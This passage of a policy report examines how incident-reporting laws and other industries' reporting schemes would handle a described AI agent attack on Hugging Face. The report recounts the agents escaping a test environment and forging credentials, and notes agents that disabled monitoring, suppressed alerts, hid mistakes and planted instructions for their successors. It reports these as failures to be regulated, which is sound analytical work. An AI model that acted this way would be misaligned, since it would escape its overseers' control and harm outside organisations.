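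**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits this item well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm, stolen code and a few days of rebuilding servers, was far below the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but the law's loss-of-control item also requires a death or injury. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) summarises the law as covering "injuries or damages", but property damage does not count under this item.

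**Deception of the developer** comes closest to fitting, because it does not require anyone to have been harmed. OpenAI's agents got around its controls and forged administrator credentials. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

Two obstacles remain to calling the incident reportable deception. First, breaking through a control isn't necessarily the same as deceiving the developer who set it up, and the agents left their messages in a system that OpenAI ran, where one of its teams saw them. Second, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, so the company would find it awkward to argue that the incident revealed no increase in risk. On balance, the state's conclusion looks like a reasonable reading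 of the law, but the deception item could also support the opposite conclusion.

A later finding might fit that item better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is closer to subverting the developer's monitoring, but whether it was reportable would again depend on deception and the level of risk.

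Under SB 53, the seriousness of most incidents depends on the injuries and financial losses they cause. The Hugging Face break-in caused relatively little of either, but it was important because of what the models had been able to do, which they might do to a hospital next time. New York and Illinois have copied SB 53's four reportable events, so the break-in would not have been reportable there either, despite their shorter deadlines.

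State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have chosen the original draft. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law, in particular by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. Ziosi (2026) likewise concludes in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

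### Whether anyone filed a report

There is no public confirmation that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to Cal OES. SB 53 does not stop a developer from voluntarily reporting an incident below the threshold, and the exemption from public records requests would probably keep such a report confidential. It is also not publicly known whether Anthropic, Meta or Google filed anything with the state.

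Cal OES's first yearly summary, due from 1 January 2027, may not settle the matter, because it covers critical safety incidents and the state does not count the break-in as one. The summary for 2026 could therefore be accurate and still omit the year's best-known AI incident.

The EU's rules were more likely to require a report. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has signed the whole of the EU's Code of Practice. The Code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach, so if that period began on 20 July, OpenAI's report to the AI Office was due by 25 July. However, an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI could argue that the EU rules were not meant for models still in the laboratory. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI did not describe as unreleased.

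It is also unknown whether the AI Office received a report. OpenAI said in September that it was working with dozens of government agencies around the world, but The Next Web could not tell whether the AI Office was among them. Under the Code, reports go to the authorities and not to the public, so OpenAI could have complied fully without the public knowing. The wiki episode, by contrast, fits none of the Code's categories neatly. It was not clearly a security breach, and it is hard to argue that filling an abandoned website with posts caused serious harm to anyone.

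### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI published its account of the incident in stages, much as a reporting scheme would require. It gave preliminary findings on 21 July and added to them on 28 and 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were calling for more detail and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, about five weeks after its first statement. This is roughly the timetable that the EU Code sets.

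The 21 July statement described one of the models as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon use it. On 28 July OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

The first statement also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. The technical report shows that the 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and that at first nobody connected it with the attack Hugging Face had announced three days earlier.

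The August report's most important addition was the history of missed warnings. The July statement had described models escaping a highly isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. The August report revealed that agents had been getting out since May and that OpenAI had restarted the tests after finding a serious compromise. An investigator with only the July statement would have looked mainly for a software flaw. With the August report, they would also ask why one team's observations had not reached another.

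The August publications also explain the models' behaviour in more depth. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. This supports OpenAI's explanation that the agents kept trying increasingly extreme methods because they had no acceptable way to give up. Other developers could use that finding when designing tests, but OpenAI could hardly have included it in a report written within a few days.

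No authority is known to have checked any of this before OpenAI published it. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate the key findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which published a separate report on the models' behaviour. Their work covers what the models did more fully than what OpenAI's managers knew and when, and the public still relies mainly on OpenAI for the latter.

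Accounts differ on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, whereas the technical report gives 17 July. A day makes little difference here, but it could decide whether a company had met a 24-hour deadline.

### OpenAI's own disclosure rules

After the wiki episode, OpenAI said that neither it nor the rest of the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from the intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. On 16 September it published one, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on earlier cases in which models had, for example, hidden mistakes from users and inserted instructions for future versions of themselves.

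Any employee can flag a possible incident under the framework. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days
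- cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days
- complex cases, such as those that may require OpenAI to notify another organisation, which have no fixed timetable.

OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face incident would have been a complex case, according to CNA, so the framework would have set no deadline for disclosing it. California and the EU instead shorten the deadline when the danger is greater. OpenAI's approach makes sense for publishing accurate explanations, since complex cases take longer to understand, but it is a poor way to warn people who may need to protect themselves, unless the company notifies them separately.

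OpenAI's framework covers much more behaviour than the laws do. Most of the six cases harmed nobody and would not have been reportable in California or the EU. The company also promised to lean towards transparency when unsure whether an incident is significant, and to report some behaviour before it can fully explain it. Other developers could learn a lot from such reports.

But the framework is voluntary, OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and there is no penalty for leaving one out. OpenAI warned that the first six cases were not a complete list and did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents the framework covers. The six cases cannot show how often models misbehave. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

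### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. Fifteen states had already demanded that the company preserve evidence. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. About a week before the subpoena, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information to Bonta's office.

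Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about how safely it tested its models, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that it created a public nuisance. Neither claim requires the state to show that the Hugging Face attack was a critical safety incident. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

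Bonta's office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The warnings described in OpenAI's technical report give this allegation some support, but they do not establish that anyone at the company foresaw an attack on an outside organisation.

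Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the Attorney General's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. It is unclear how many of the 80 involved a break-in at another organisation. If the allegation is right and nobody was injured, OpenAI could have lost control of its models 80 times without having to file a report under SB 53's loss-of-control item.

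The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the inquiry and answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. If so, even subpoenas got the state little beyond what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He cited the technical report, the independent report, the notices to affected organisations and the stronger safeguards. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

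## Should reports pass through an intermediary?

No law required Hugging Face and OpenAI to share what each knew about the July 2026 attack, and no third party held both accounts. In several older industries, reports reach the authority through an intermediary that can add evidence or combine related reports. The intermediary can also delay a report or change what the authority learns from it.

Some intermediaries only relay messages. The National Response Center, for example, takes emergency calls from US pipeline operators and passes them on. Others have much more influence. US hospitals report many injuries from medical devices to the manufacturer, which reports to the regulator. Offshore drilling companies report equipment failures to a statistics agency that must keep their identities secret, even from the drilling regulator. In some cases the rules also require a report to go straight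 to the regulator. Filing in parallel takes little extra effort and reduces most of the disadvantages of an intermediary.

### Medical devices: reporting through the manufacturer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets its reporting rules for medical devices in 21 CFR Part 803. The rules apply to manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes. Where a report goes depends on who files it and how serious the harm was.

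| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or similar facility | FDA and manufacturer, 10 working days | Manufacturer, 10 working days (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | No duty |
| Importer | FDA and manufacturer, 30 days | FDA and manufacturer, 30 days | Manufacturer, 30 days |
| Manufacturer | FDA, 30 days | FDA, 30 days | FDA, 30 days |

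A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The duty to report begins when information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to the harm, including through a user's mistake in operating it. A manufacturer has only five working days to report if it learns that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

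Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, delivers too much. On Monday 1 June 2026 the hospital's medical staff realise that the pump may have harmed the patient. If the patient has died, the hospital must report to both the FDA and the manufacturer by 15 June. If the manufacturer first learns of the death from that report, it must send its own report to the FDA by 15 July. The FDA then has two accounts of the same death, from organisations with different interests.

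If the patient survives with a permanent injury, the hospital has to tell only the manufacturer. The FDA may not hear about the injury until 15 July, 44 days after hospital staff first suspected the pump.

The FDA may also receive no report from the manufacturer. The manufacturer need not report an injury if it has information from which a medically qualified person would reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the injury. That person can be a doctor, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, and can work for the manufacturer. The manufacturer must keep a record of its reasoning, which FDA inspectors can read, but they might not read it until long after the event.

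A manufacturer that does report can still reinterpret what happened. It might conclude that a nurse entered the wrong dose. That could well be true, but if a confusing display made the mistake easy, the explanation would draw attention away from the design. If the patient died, the FDA could compare this explanation with the hospital's own report, but for an injury it would have no separate report from the hospital at that stage.

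The rules give the FDA one way to notice that a manufacturer has not reported an event. By 1 January each year, hospitals must send the FDA a summary of the events they reported, with a brief description of each and where they sent the report. For an injury in June, though, the summary could arrive seven months later.

Near misses are even more likely to go unreported. If a nurse notices the pump running too fast and stops it in time, the hospital has no duty to tell anyone. The manufacturer would have to report a dangerous malfunction, but only if somebody told the manufacturer about it.

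Involving the manufacturer has real advantages despite these problems. It knows how the pump works, can test the one that failed, and may have heard of the same fault at other hospitals. The rules require it to investigate each event and seek information the hospital left out, although the finished reports are not always complete. It can also correct the design, which neither the hospital nor the FDA can do.

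### Offshore drilling: reporting to a neutral custodian

A blowout preventer is a large assembly of valves that can seal an oil or gas well if fluid surges up it. The US reporting rule for this equipment, *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components* (eCFR, 30 CFR 250.730), defines a failure as any condition that prevents the equipment from meeting its functional specification. The definition applies even if nobody was hurt, and the company does not have to judge how serious the failure was.

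The company operating the well must send written notice within 30 days of discovering and identifying the failure. It must start an investigation within 90 days of the failure and finish within 120 days of starting. If a valve failed on 1 June 2026 and the operator noticed at once, the notice would be due by 1 July and the investigation could run until 28 December. The operator can ask for more time. These periods are long partly because the equipment may be on the seabed, where crews cannot always retrieve it safely in the middle of a job.

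The notice and the analysis go to the equipment's manufacturer, the drilling regulator (the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, or BSEE) and any third party that BSEE designates. BSEE has designated the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), which collects the reports through a programme called SafeOCS.

BSEE's institutional position has changed recently. In July, Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that the Interior Department was combining two offshore bureaus, which critics consider a reversal of reforms made after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. In August, the department proposed new Arctic drilling rules through a body called the Marine Minerals Administration, according to Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*. The reporting rule still referred to BSEE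 that month.

BTS collects data about oil wells even though it is a transport agency. SafeOCS (2025) staff told drilling companies at a meeting that a main reason was its legal power to keep data confidential under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. BTS may use the reports only for statistics, not for enforcement, and cannot disclose identifiable data without the company's consent. Violations can bring a felony charge and a fine of up to $250,000. BSEE cannot offer this confidentiality under the act.

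The Bureau of Transportation Statistics received 337 failure reports through SafeOCS for 2023 and 5,562 for 2017 to 2023, according to its *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023). On average, 86.5% of the failures were found during maintenance, inspection and testing, when the equipment was not in operation. Only two of the 5,562 released more than a barrel of well fluid into the sea. SafeOCS therefore mostly collects near misses, which California's definition of a critical safety incident would largely exclude.

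### What the drilling regulator cannot see

For several years BSEE had the operators send these reports to SafeOCS instead of to BSEE itself. BSEE could see totals and trends but could not open the individual reports. One BTS chart, which identifies companies only by letter, compares each operator's share of drilling activity with its share of reported failures. Two operators with about the same amount of activity reported very different numbers of failures. BTS suggests that equipment, procedures, maintenance or underreporting could explain such differences. An inspector would want to visit a company with poor maintenance or missing reports, but could not tell from the chart which company it was.

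BSEE made a similar complaint in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2022), which proposed that the reports go to the regulator again. BSEE argued that it could not deal with failures in time if it learned of them only from BTS's annual report. It also wanted to find companies with more failures than average, since this might be evidence of poor maintenance.

The industry replied that BSEE already had plenty of information. In comments submitted with six other trade associations, the American Petroleum Institute (2022) pointed to regular rig inspections, weekly reports on each well, and manufacturers' investigation reports. It also noted that BTS updated a public dashboard every month, and suggested that BSEE ask BTS for data more often. More frequent requests would have shortened the delay, but BTS would still have had to withhold the companies' identities.

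BSEE now receives its own report of each blowout preventer failure, so it can see much more, though a BSEE official told the SafeOCS meeting that this report contains only a subset of the information that BTS gets. Some gaps remain because SafeOCS also runs a voluntary near-miss programme with the same confidentiality, and because BSEE doesn't automatically get a copy of failure reports for another group of safety valves. eCFR's *What SPPE failure reporting procedures must I follow* requires the operator to notify the manufacturer and BSEE unless BSEE has designated a third party, and BSEE has designated BTS.

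### Weighing the two kinds of intermediary

A manufacturer and a neutral custodian have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Manufacturer (medical devices) | Neutral custodian (offshore drilling) |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the design and can test the device | Experts review reports but do not examine equipment |
| Interest in the outcome | May face blame, lawsuits or a recall | No stake in any company's equipment |
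| Pooled data | Mainly its own products | All operators that report |
| Filtering | Can decide that an event is not reportable | Removes identities |
| Ability to fix the fault | Can change the design | None |

The strongest evidence for a custodian is what it can learn by pooling reports. Pressure regulators, part of the blowout preventer's control system, made up less than 3% of the components on a typical rig with two undersea preventers but 11.4% of the undersea failures. An operator with a few broken regulators could easily have attributed them to chance. In January 2026 SafeOCS published a study of another type of safety valve, which combined data on failures from 2017 to 2024 with information from the valves' manufacturers. Outside researchers can also apply to use SafeOCS data on BTS's premises, according to a catalogue maintained by the US National Science Foundation.

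The case that confidentiality produces candid reports is weaker. The American Petroleum Institute argues that confidentiality encourages "full and frank reporting" and that companies disclosed more after the 2016 rules. Operators have filed thousands of reports about harmless failures, which suggests some willingness to cooperate. But only 9 of the 22 operators active in 2023 reported any failures. Some of the others may have had none to report, since the operators that reported at least once between 2017 and 2023 carried out 94.2% of drilling activity in those years.

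"Stack pulls" are a better test. In a stack pull, a failure forces the crew to remove a blowout preventer that is already in use, which is expensive and hard to overlook. BTS checked the weekly well reports that operators send to BSEE and found 51 stack pulls between 2019 and 2023 that nobody had reported to SafeOCS, just over half of all those it knew about. BTS had promised to keep companies' names secret, so fear of exposure was probably not the only reason they failed to report. A larger share went unreported on rigs with preventers above the water, where ordinary drill crews and mechanics look after the equipment, than on rigs with dedicated undersea engineers. Some crews may not have known about the duty to report or had time for it.

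An intermediary can dilute responsibility. BTS could find the missing reports only because BSEE gave it the well data, and it had no power to enforce the rule. BSEE had that power but could not find the missing reports itself, because it did not have the SafeOCS reports to compare with its well data. Medical device reporting has a similar weakness, because a hospital that has told the manufacturer about an injury has done its duty for the time being, even if the manufacturer decides not to tell the FDA.

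### How parallel filing helps

Under parallel filing, the reporter sends its account to the intermediary and the authority separately. The authority doesn't have to wait for the intermediary or rely on it to disclose the event. It can also compare the reporter's account with the intermediary's. The FDA's rules require parallel filing for deaths in hospitals but not for serious injuries.

BSEE adopted parallel filing as a compromise. It first required failure reports in 2016, soon began collecting them through the third-party program SafeOCS, and wrote that arrangement into its rules in 2019. In 2022 it proposed to remove the third party. After the industry objected, the final rule of August 2023 required operators to send failure data to both BSEE and the third party.

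The industry's main worry is that BSEE's copy has less protection. At the 2025 meeting, BSEE's official said that if someone requested a report under the Freedom of Information Act, government lawyers would review it for exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. Most companies were marking their reports as proprietary to prepare for this. BSEE is also an enforcement agency, so companies might write more cautiously for it than for BTS. There is no good evidence yet on whether they do. Failure reports fell by 35% in 2023, but the new rule came out late in the year, so it can explain little of the fall. BTS thinks better performance may have contributed.

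In February 2026, BSEE's *Revisions to the 2023 Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Rule* proposed that BSEE stop requiring its own copy and that operators get 120 days instead of 90 to start an investigation. BSEE expected no harm to safety because it would still have access to results and trends. Its explanation does not mention its 2022 concern that trends alone would not show which companies were maintaining their equipment badly. The rule still required both copies on 11 August 2026.

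The proposal provides a useful estimate of the cost of parallel filing. BSEE calculated that all its changes together, including one to unrelated paperwork, would save the industry $434,412 over ten years. That is about $43,000 a year for all offshore operators combined, which seems a small price for letting the regulator read the reports.

Companies may also not realise they have to file twice. When SafeOCS announced an updated form in January 2026, it told operators to send their reports to BTS and did not mention BSEE's copy. A single form that went to both agencies would avoid this, and each agency could still apply its own confidentiality rules.

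### Possible intermediaries for AI reports

**From deployer to developer.** A deployer is in much the same position as a hospital. A bank may learn that its chatbot has given a customer disastrous advice, but the developer of the underlying model is better able to investigate why and to check whether other customers have the same problem. The state laws do not require the bank to tell anyone. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 26 will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Deployers will therefore file in parallel for serious injuries as well as deaths, whereas the FDA requires hospitals to do so only for deaths.

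A report about an AI product can also have to pass through more companies than one about an infusion pump. The bank may have bought its chatbot from a software company that rents the model from a developer. If each company had ten working days to pass a report on, the developer might not receive it for four weeks. A single deadline for the whole chain, starting when the first company learns of the incident, would be better.

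The authority's copy could go to an existing regulator instead of a new AI agency. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that incident reports uncover. A banking regulator, for example, may already have the power to make a bank withdraw its chatbot, whatever the developer thinks caused the problem.

Cloud hosts, the companies that rent out computing power, can see things that a developer might miss or prefer not to report, such as an unexpected transfer of a very large file or agents contacting unfamiliar servers. They usually know much less than the developer about what the model was trying to do. Several of the largest also develop AI models, so a developer that had to report through one of them would be giving a competitor details of its failures. A cloud host would be more useful as a separate witness that reports directly to the authority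 than as an intermediary.

**Outside evaluators** have the technical knowledge that most authorities lack. METR and Redwood Research studied the behaviour of OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face attack. This went further than the work of BTS's experts, who do not examine failed equipment or interview the people involved. But evaluators depend on developers for access, and they cannot promise confidentiality as BTS can, because a court could order a private evaluator to hand over its files unless a law protected them. Evaluators are therefore better suited to checking a developer's report than to being its only recipient.

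A public custodian like SafeOCS could collect near misses from every developer, including many that the current laws leave out. But it would face two problems that are less severe for BTS. Frontier developers are so few that replacing their names with letters would hide very little. An AI incident may also threaten other organisations within hours, and a custodian that cannot disclose who filed a report would struggle to warn them. The custodian could reasonably be the main recipient for minor near misses, but serious incidents should also go, at the same time, to an authority that can act on them.

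**The organisation harmed** has the least reason to protect the developer and may be the first to notice an incident, as Hugging Face was. It should be able to report to the authority, as it can in California, without going through the company whose model attacked it.

Hugging Face's evidence would have been more useful to an authority that already had a report of the 5 July compromise at OpenAI. On the day Hugging Face announced the attack, an official could have asked OpenAI whether the agents were its own, which might have saved four days.

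## How do authorities check that a report is complete and true?

Reporting schemes tend to check completeness much more thoroughly than truth, because an authority can see at a glance that a field on a form is empty. To discover that an answer is false or misleading, it needs other evidence and somebody who understands it. The table lists the main checks, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
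|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Blank answers | Wrong or vague answers |
| Duty to explain missing items | Gaps that the company could fill now or later | Facts left out of an answer that looks finished |
| Follow-up questions | Vague answers and contradictions | Facts that nobody thinks to ask about |
| Comparison with other sources | False statements, omissions and events that nobody reported | Events that only the company recorded |
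| Audits | Missing reports and poor procedures | Records that the company never kept |
| Penalties for omission | Nothing directly, but they give companies a reason to check their own reports | Omissions that no other check finds |

Penalties can deter a company from filing a false or incomplete report, but only if the company thinks one of the other checks might catch it.

### Data quality in European aviation

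The European Union has unusually explicit rules about the quality of aviation reports. Article 7 of its *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires airlines and other aviation organisations, national authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) to have processes for checking their data. Every mandatory report in their databases must contain eight kinds of information: a headline, filing details, the date, the place, a classification, a narrative, the type of event and a rating of the risk. Some events require further details, such as the aircraft's registration, the phase of flight and whether the weather was relevant if an aircraft was involved.

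Aviation rules on missing information are fairly lenient. EASA's *Guidance Material — Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 and its implementing rules* (2022) forbids organisations to leave a relevant field blank but lets them enter "unknown". Under the regulation, they should avoid this where possible and fill the gap later. They don't have to give a reason, so an authority cannot tell from the record whether the organisation couldn't find the information or didn't try.

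The regulation sets no format for reports from pilots and mechanics, so their employer has to code what they write into these fields. Suppose a pilot writes that a controller told them to cross a runway while another aircraft was about to land. Someone at the airline might code this as a navigation error by the crew. Every field would be filled in, but an analyst searching the database for air traffic control errors would miss the event.

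The regulation addresses this problem by requiring checks that the stored report is consistent with the information first collected. EASA's guidance adds checks for data-entry errors, missing mandatory data, and misuse of ADREP, the international system of codes for aviation events.

The national authority must then review the airline's risk rating, change it if necessary and endorse it under a common European scheme. This makes it harder for an airline to hide a serious event by rating it as minor, as long as the report's narrative reveals the danger. The authority doesn't have to investigate every event in detail. EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* allows it to close a case on receipt if no action is needed, but it should look again if a second report of the same event casts doubt on its first assessment. Second reports are fairly likely because the regulation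 requires people in many different jobs to report. After a near collision, for example, both captains and the controller may have to report.

Organisations must also send their reports in a format that the authority can load directly into ECCAIRS, the software that European authorities share. Large airlines can generate standard files, and smaller organisations can use online forms that show which fields are mandatory. National authorities pass the reports to a central European database within 30 days of recording them. Reports go through further quality checks there, and the authority that sent a report learns whether it passed.

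Even with a shared format, two people may code the same event differently. *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* (NoA DQT WG, 2022), from a working group of safety analysts, explains how to complete the mandatory fields so that data from different countries match. The group strongly advises reporters and authorities to follow it, but the guidance isn't mandatory.

Nearly all of these checks examine the report without establishing what happened, so an airline's report could pass every one of them even if the pilot misremembered the event. Finding out what really happened is mainly the job of separate safety investigation authorities, which look into accidents and serious incidents. They have full access to the reports in their national database, partly so they can decide which other events to investigate.

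The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that the quality and completeness of reports improved considerably between 2015 and 2019, while the number of reports grew from just over 200,000 to 291,458. The evidence on the checks themselves is weaker and comes largely from what national authorities told the Commission's researchers. The Commission concluded that organisations and authorities had "at least partially" put the checks in place, but it could not be certain that the regulation was responsible, because some of them already existed.

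Staff did most of the checking by hand, and member states were strongly concerned about whether they had enough people. In 2019 they handled about 800 reports a day in total. Authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyse them. At one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives thought it was unclear what happened to a report after they submitted it. The Commission believed that this lack of feedback made people somewhat less willing to report.

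AI regulators could easily repeat this mistake. Mandatory fields make reports easier to compare, but each one takes time to complete and check, and an authority with few staff may do little besides check them.

### The US order on automated vehicle crashes

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to answer every question on the crash form or state why it cannot. If the company doesn't yet have a fact, it must send what it has by the deadline and add the rest later. A reason is more useful than "unknown" because NHTSA can tell from it what to ask for next, such as data the company has not yet recovered from the car.

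The order took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions. "Level 2" systems steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The 30-second window means a company can't leave out a crash just because the system handed control back to the driver right before impact.

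| | Five-day report | Monthly report |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Automated driving and Level 2 | Automated driving only |
| Crashes covered | Death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck, or an air bag deployed; for automated driving, also a vehicle towed away | Other crashes with property damage above $1,000, and some with less |
| Deadline | Five calendar days after notice | 15th of the month after notice |
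| Updates | By the 15th of the month after materially new information arrives | No regular duty |

The deadline runs from "notice", which the order defines broadly to include a news article, customer complaint or lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. A carmaker therefore cannot delay a report by investigating first, though a developer might be able to under California's AI law.

Under the order, NHTSA gives up one useful check, which is comparing different companies' accounts of the same crash. Several companies may be responsible for the same car, such as its manufacturer and its software supplier. Only one of them has to report a crash, unless another has materially different information. This avoids duplicates, but NHTSA may never learn whether the manufacturer agrees with the supplier's account. In European aviation, the authority is more likely to have two accounts to compare.

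Companies also make mistakes in the fields they complete. Under earlier versions of the order, some reported that a car had an automated driving system when it had a Level 2 system, and others did the reverse. A check for blank fields would not catch these errors. They matter because the two technologies have different reporting rules, and because misclassified reports could make one technology look more dangerous than it is. NHTSA is working with the companies to correct the data.

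### How Cruise's reports misled NHTSA

When a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company had to report on the stricter timetable in NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, gives the clearest account of the sequence of events. The car dragged the pedestrian because it did not detect that she was underneath it and tried to pull over.

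Cruise later acknowledged that more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, including senior leaders and some of the staff who briefed officials that day. They planned to play the full video of the crash and let it "speak for itself". Cruise assumed that the officials would ask questions and that it could then explain what the car had done.

The plan failed because the video didn't play properly. Connection problems affected all but one of the first meetings on 3 October, according to a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, quoted by InsideEVs. When Cruise met NHTSA by videoconference, the part showing the dragging did not play. Cruise's employees had already summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging, and they did not mention it then.

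That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report, and the same day it gave NHTSA a copy of the video. Cruise did not correct the omission in its ten-day report. NHTSA discovered it by watching the video.

Cruise had also misled California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met on 3 October, according to a Cruise statement reprinted by TipRanks. Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide and later recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported.

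Cruise's motive seems to have been fairly ordinary. Luu, who summarized the law firm's report in detail, notes that the company's leaders were fixated on correcting inaccurate stories that their car had caused the accident. So they talked about the human driver who had hit the pedestrian first, and left out other important facts. Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video, according to Fortune (2024). An AI developer whose customer had misused its model could feel the same temptation and write a report mostly about the customer.

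Cruise reached two settlements over its reports, which cost it $2 million in total.

| | NHTSA consent order | Deferred prosecution agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2024 | November 2024 |
| Payment | $1.5 million civil penalty | $500,000 criminal fine |
| Length | Two years, with an optional third | Three years |
| Main duties | Plan for better reporting, quarterly meetings | Safety compliance programme, annual reports to prosecutors, cooperation with investigations |

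The Products Liability Law Reporter is one source for the terms of the consent order. Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted this, and prosecutors can still take the charge to court if it breaks its agreement with them. They treated Cruise relatively leniently, in part because it had investigated itself thoroughly, published the findings and parted with the employees responsible.

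The law firm had been less severe, concluding that relying on a video that would not play did not quite amount to concealing the truth, according to NPR's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). The two findings may not conflict, because the firm was judging what Cruise did in the meetings and the criminal charge concerned the written report. Cruise could at least claim that it had tried to show the dragging in the meetings, a defense it did not have for the report.

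### What would have caught the omission?

Cruise's report looked complete but misled NHTSA. More specific questions might have helped. If the form had asked whether the car moved again after the impact, Cruise would have had to disclose the movement or lie outright.

But specific questions work only for events that somebody foresaw. NHTSA could learn from Cruise and add a question because crashes are fairly similar to one another. AI incidents vary much more. Few people designing a form in 2025 would have thought to ask whether a model's agents had been leaving one another messages, which turned out to be an important warning sign before the Hugging Face attack.

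The video shows another way a company can provide information without really disclosing it. NHTSA received the evidence on the first day, but Cruise did not tell the agency what to look for. A minute or two of video is quick to watch, but an AI developer could hand over millions of lines of logs in which only a few matter and claim that it had hidden nothing. An authority could guard against this by requiring the company to describe the worst thing that happened and identify the part of the evidence that shows it.

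NHTSA's current update rule might not have helped. A company must update a five-day report when it receives materially new or different information. Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed, so it might have argued that it had nothing new to add. The order uses "should" rather than "must" when it tells companies to contact NHTSA as soon as possible after discovering an error. Cruise would still have broken the order by failing to report fully initially. A rule that required companies to correct any known omission would be simpler.

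### Questions, comparisons, audits and penalties

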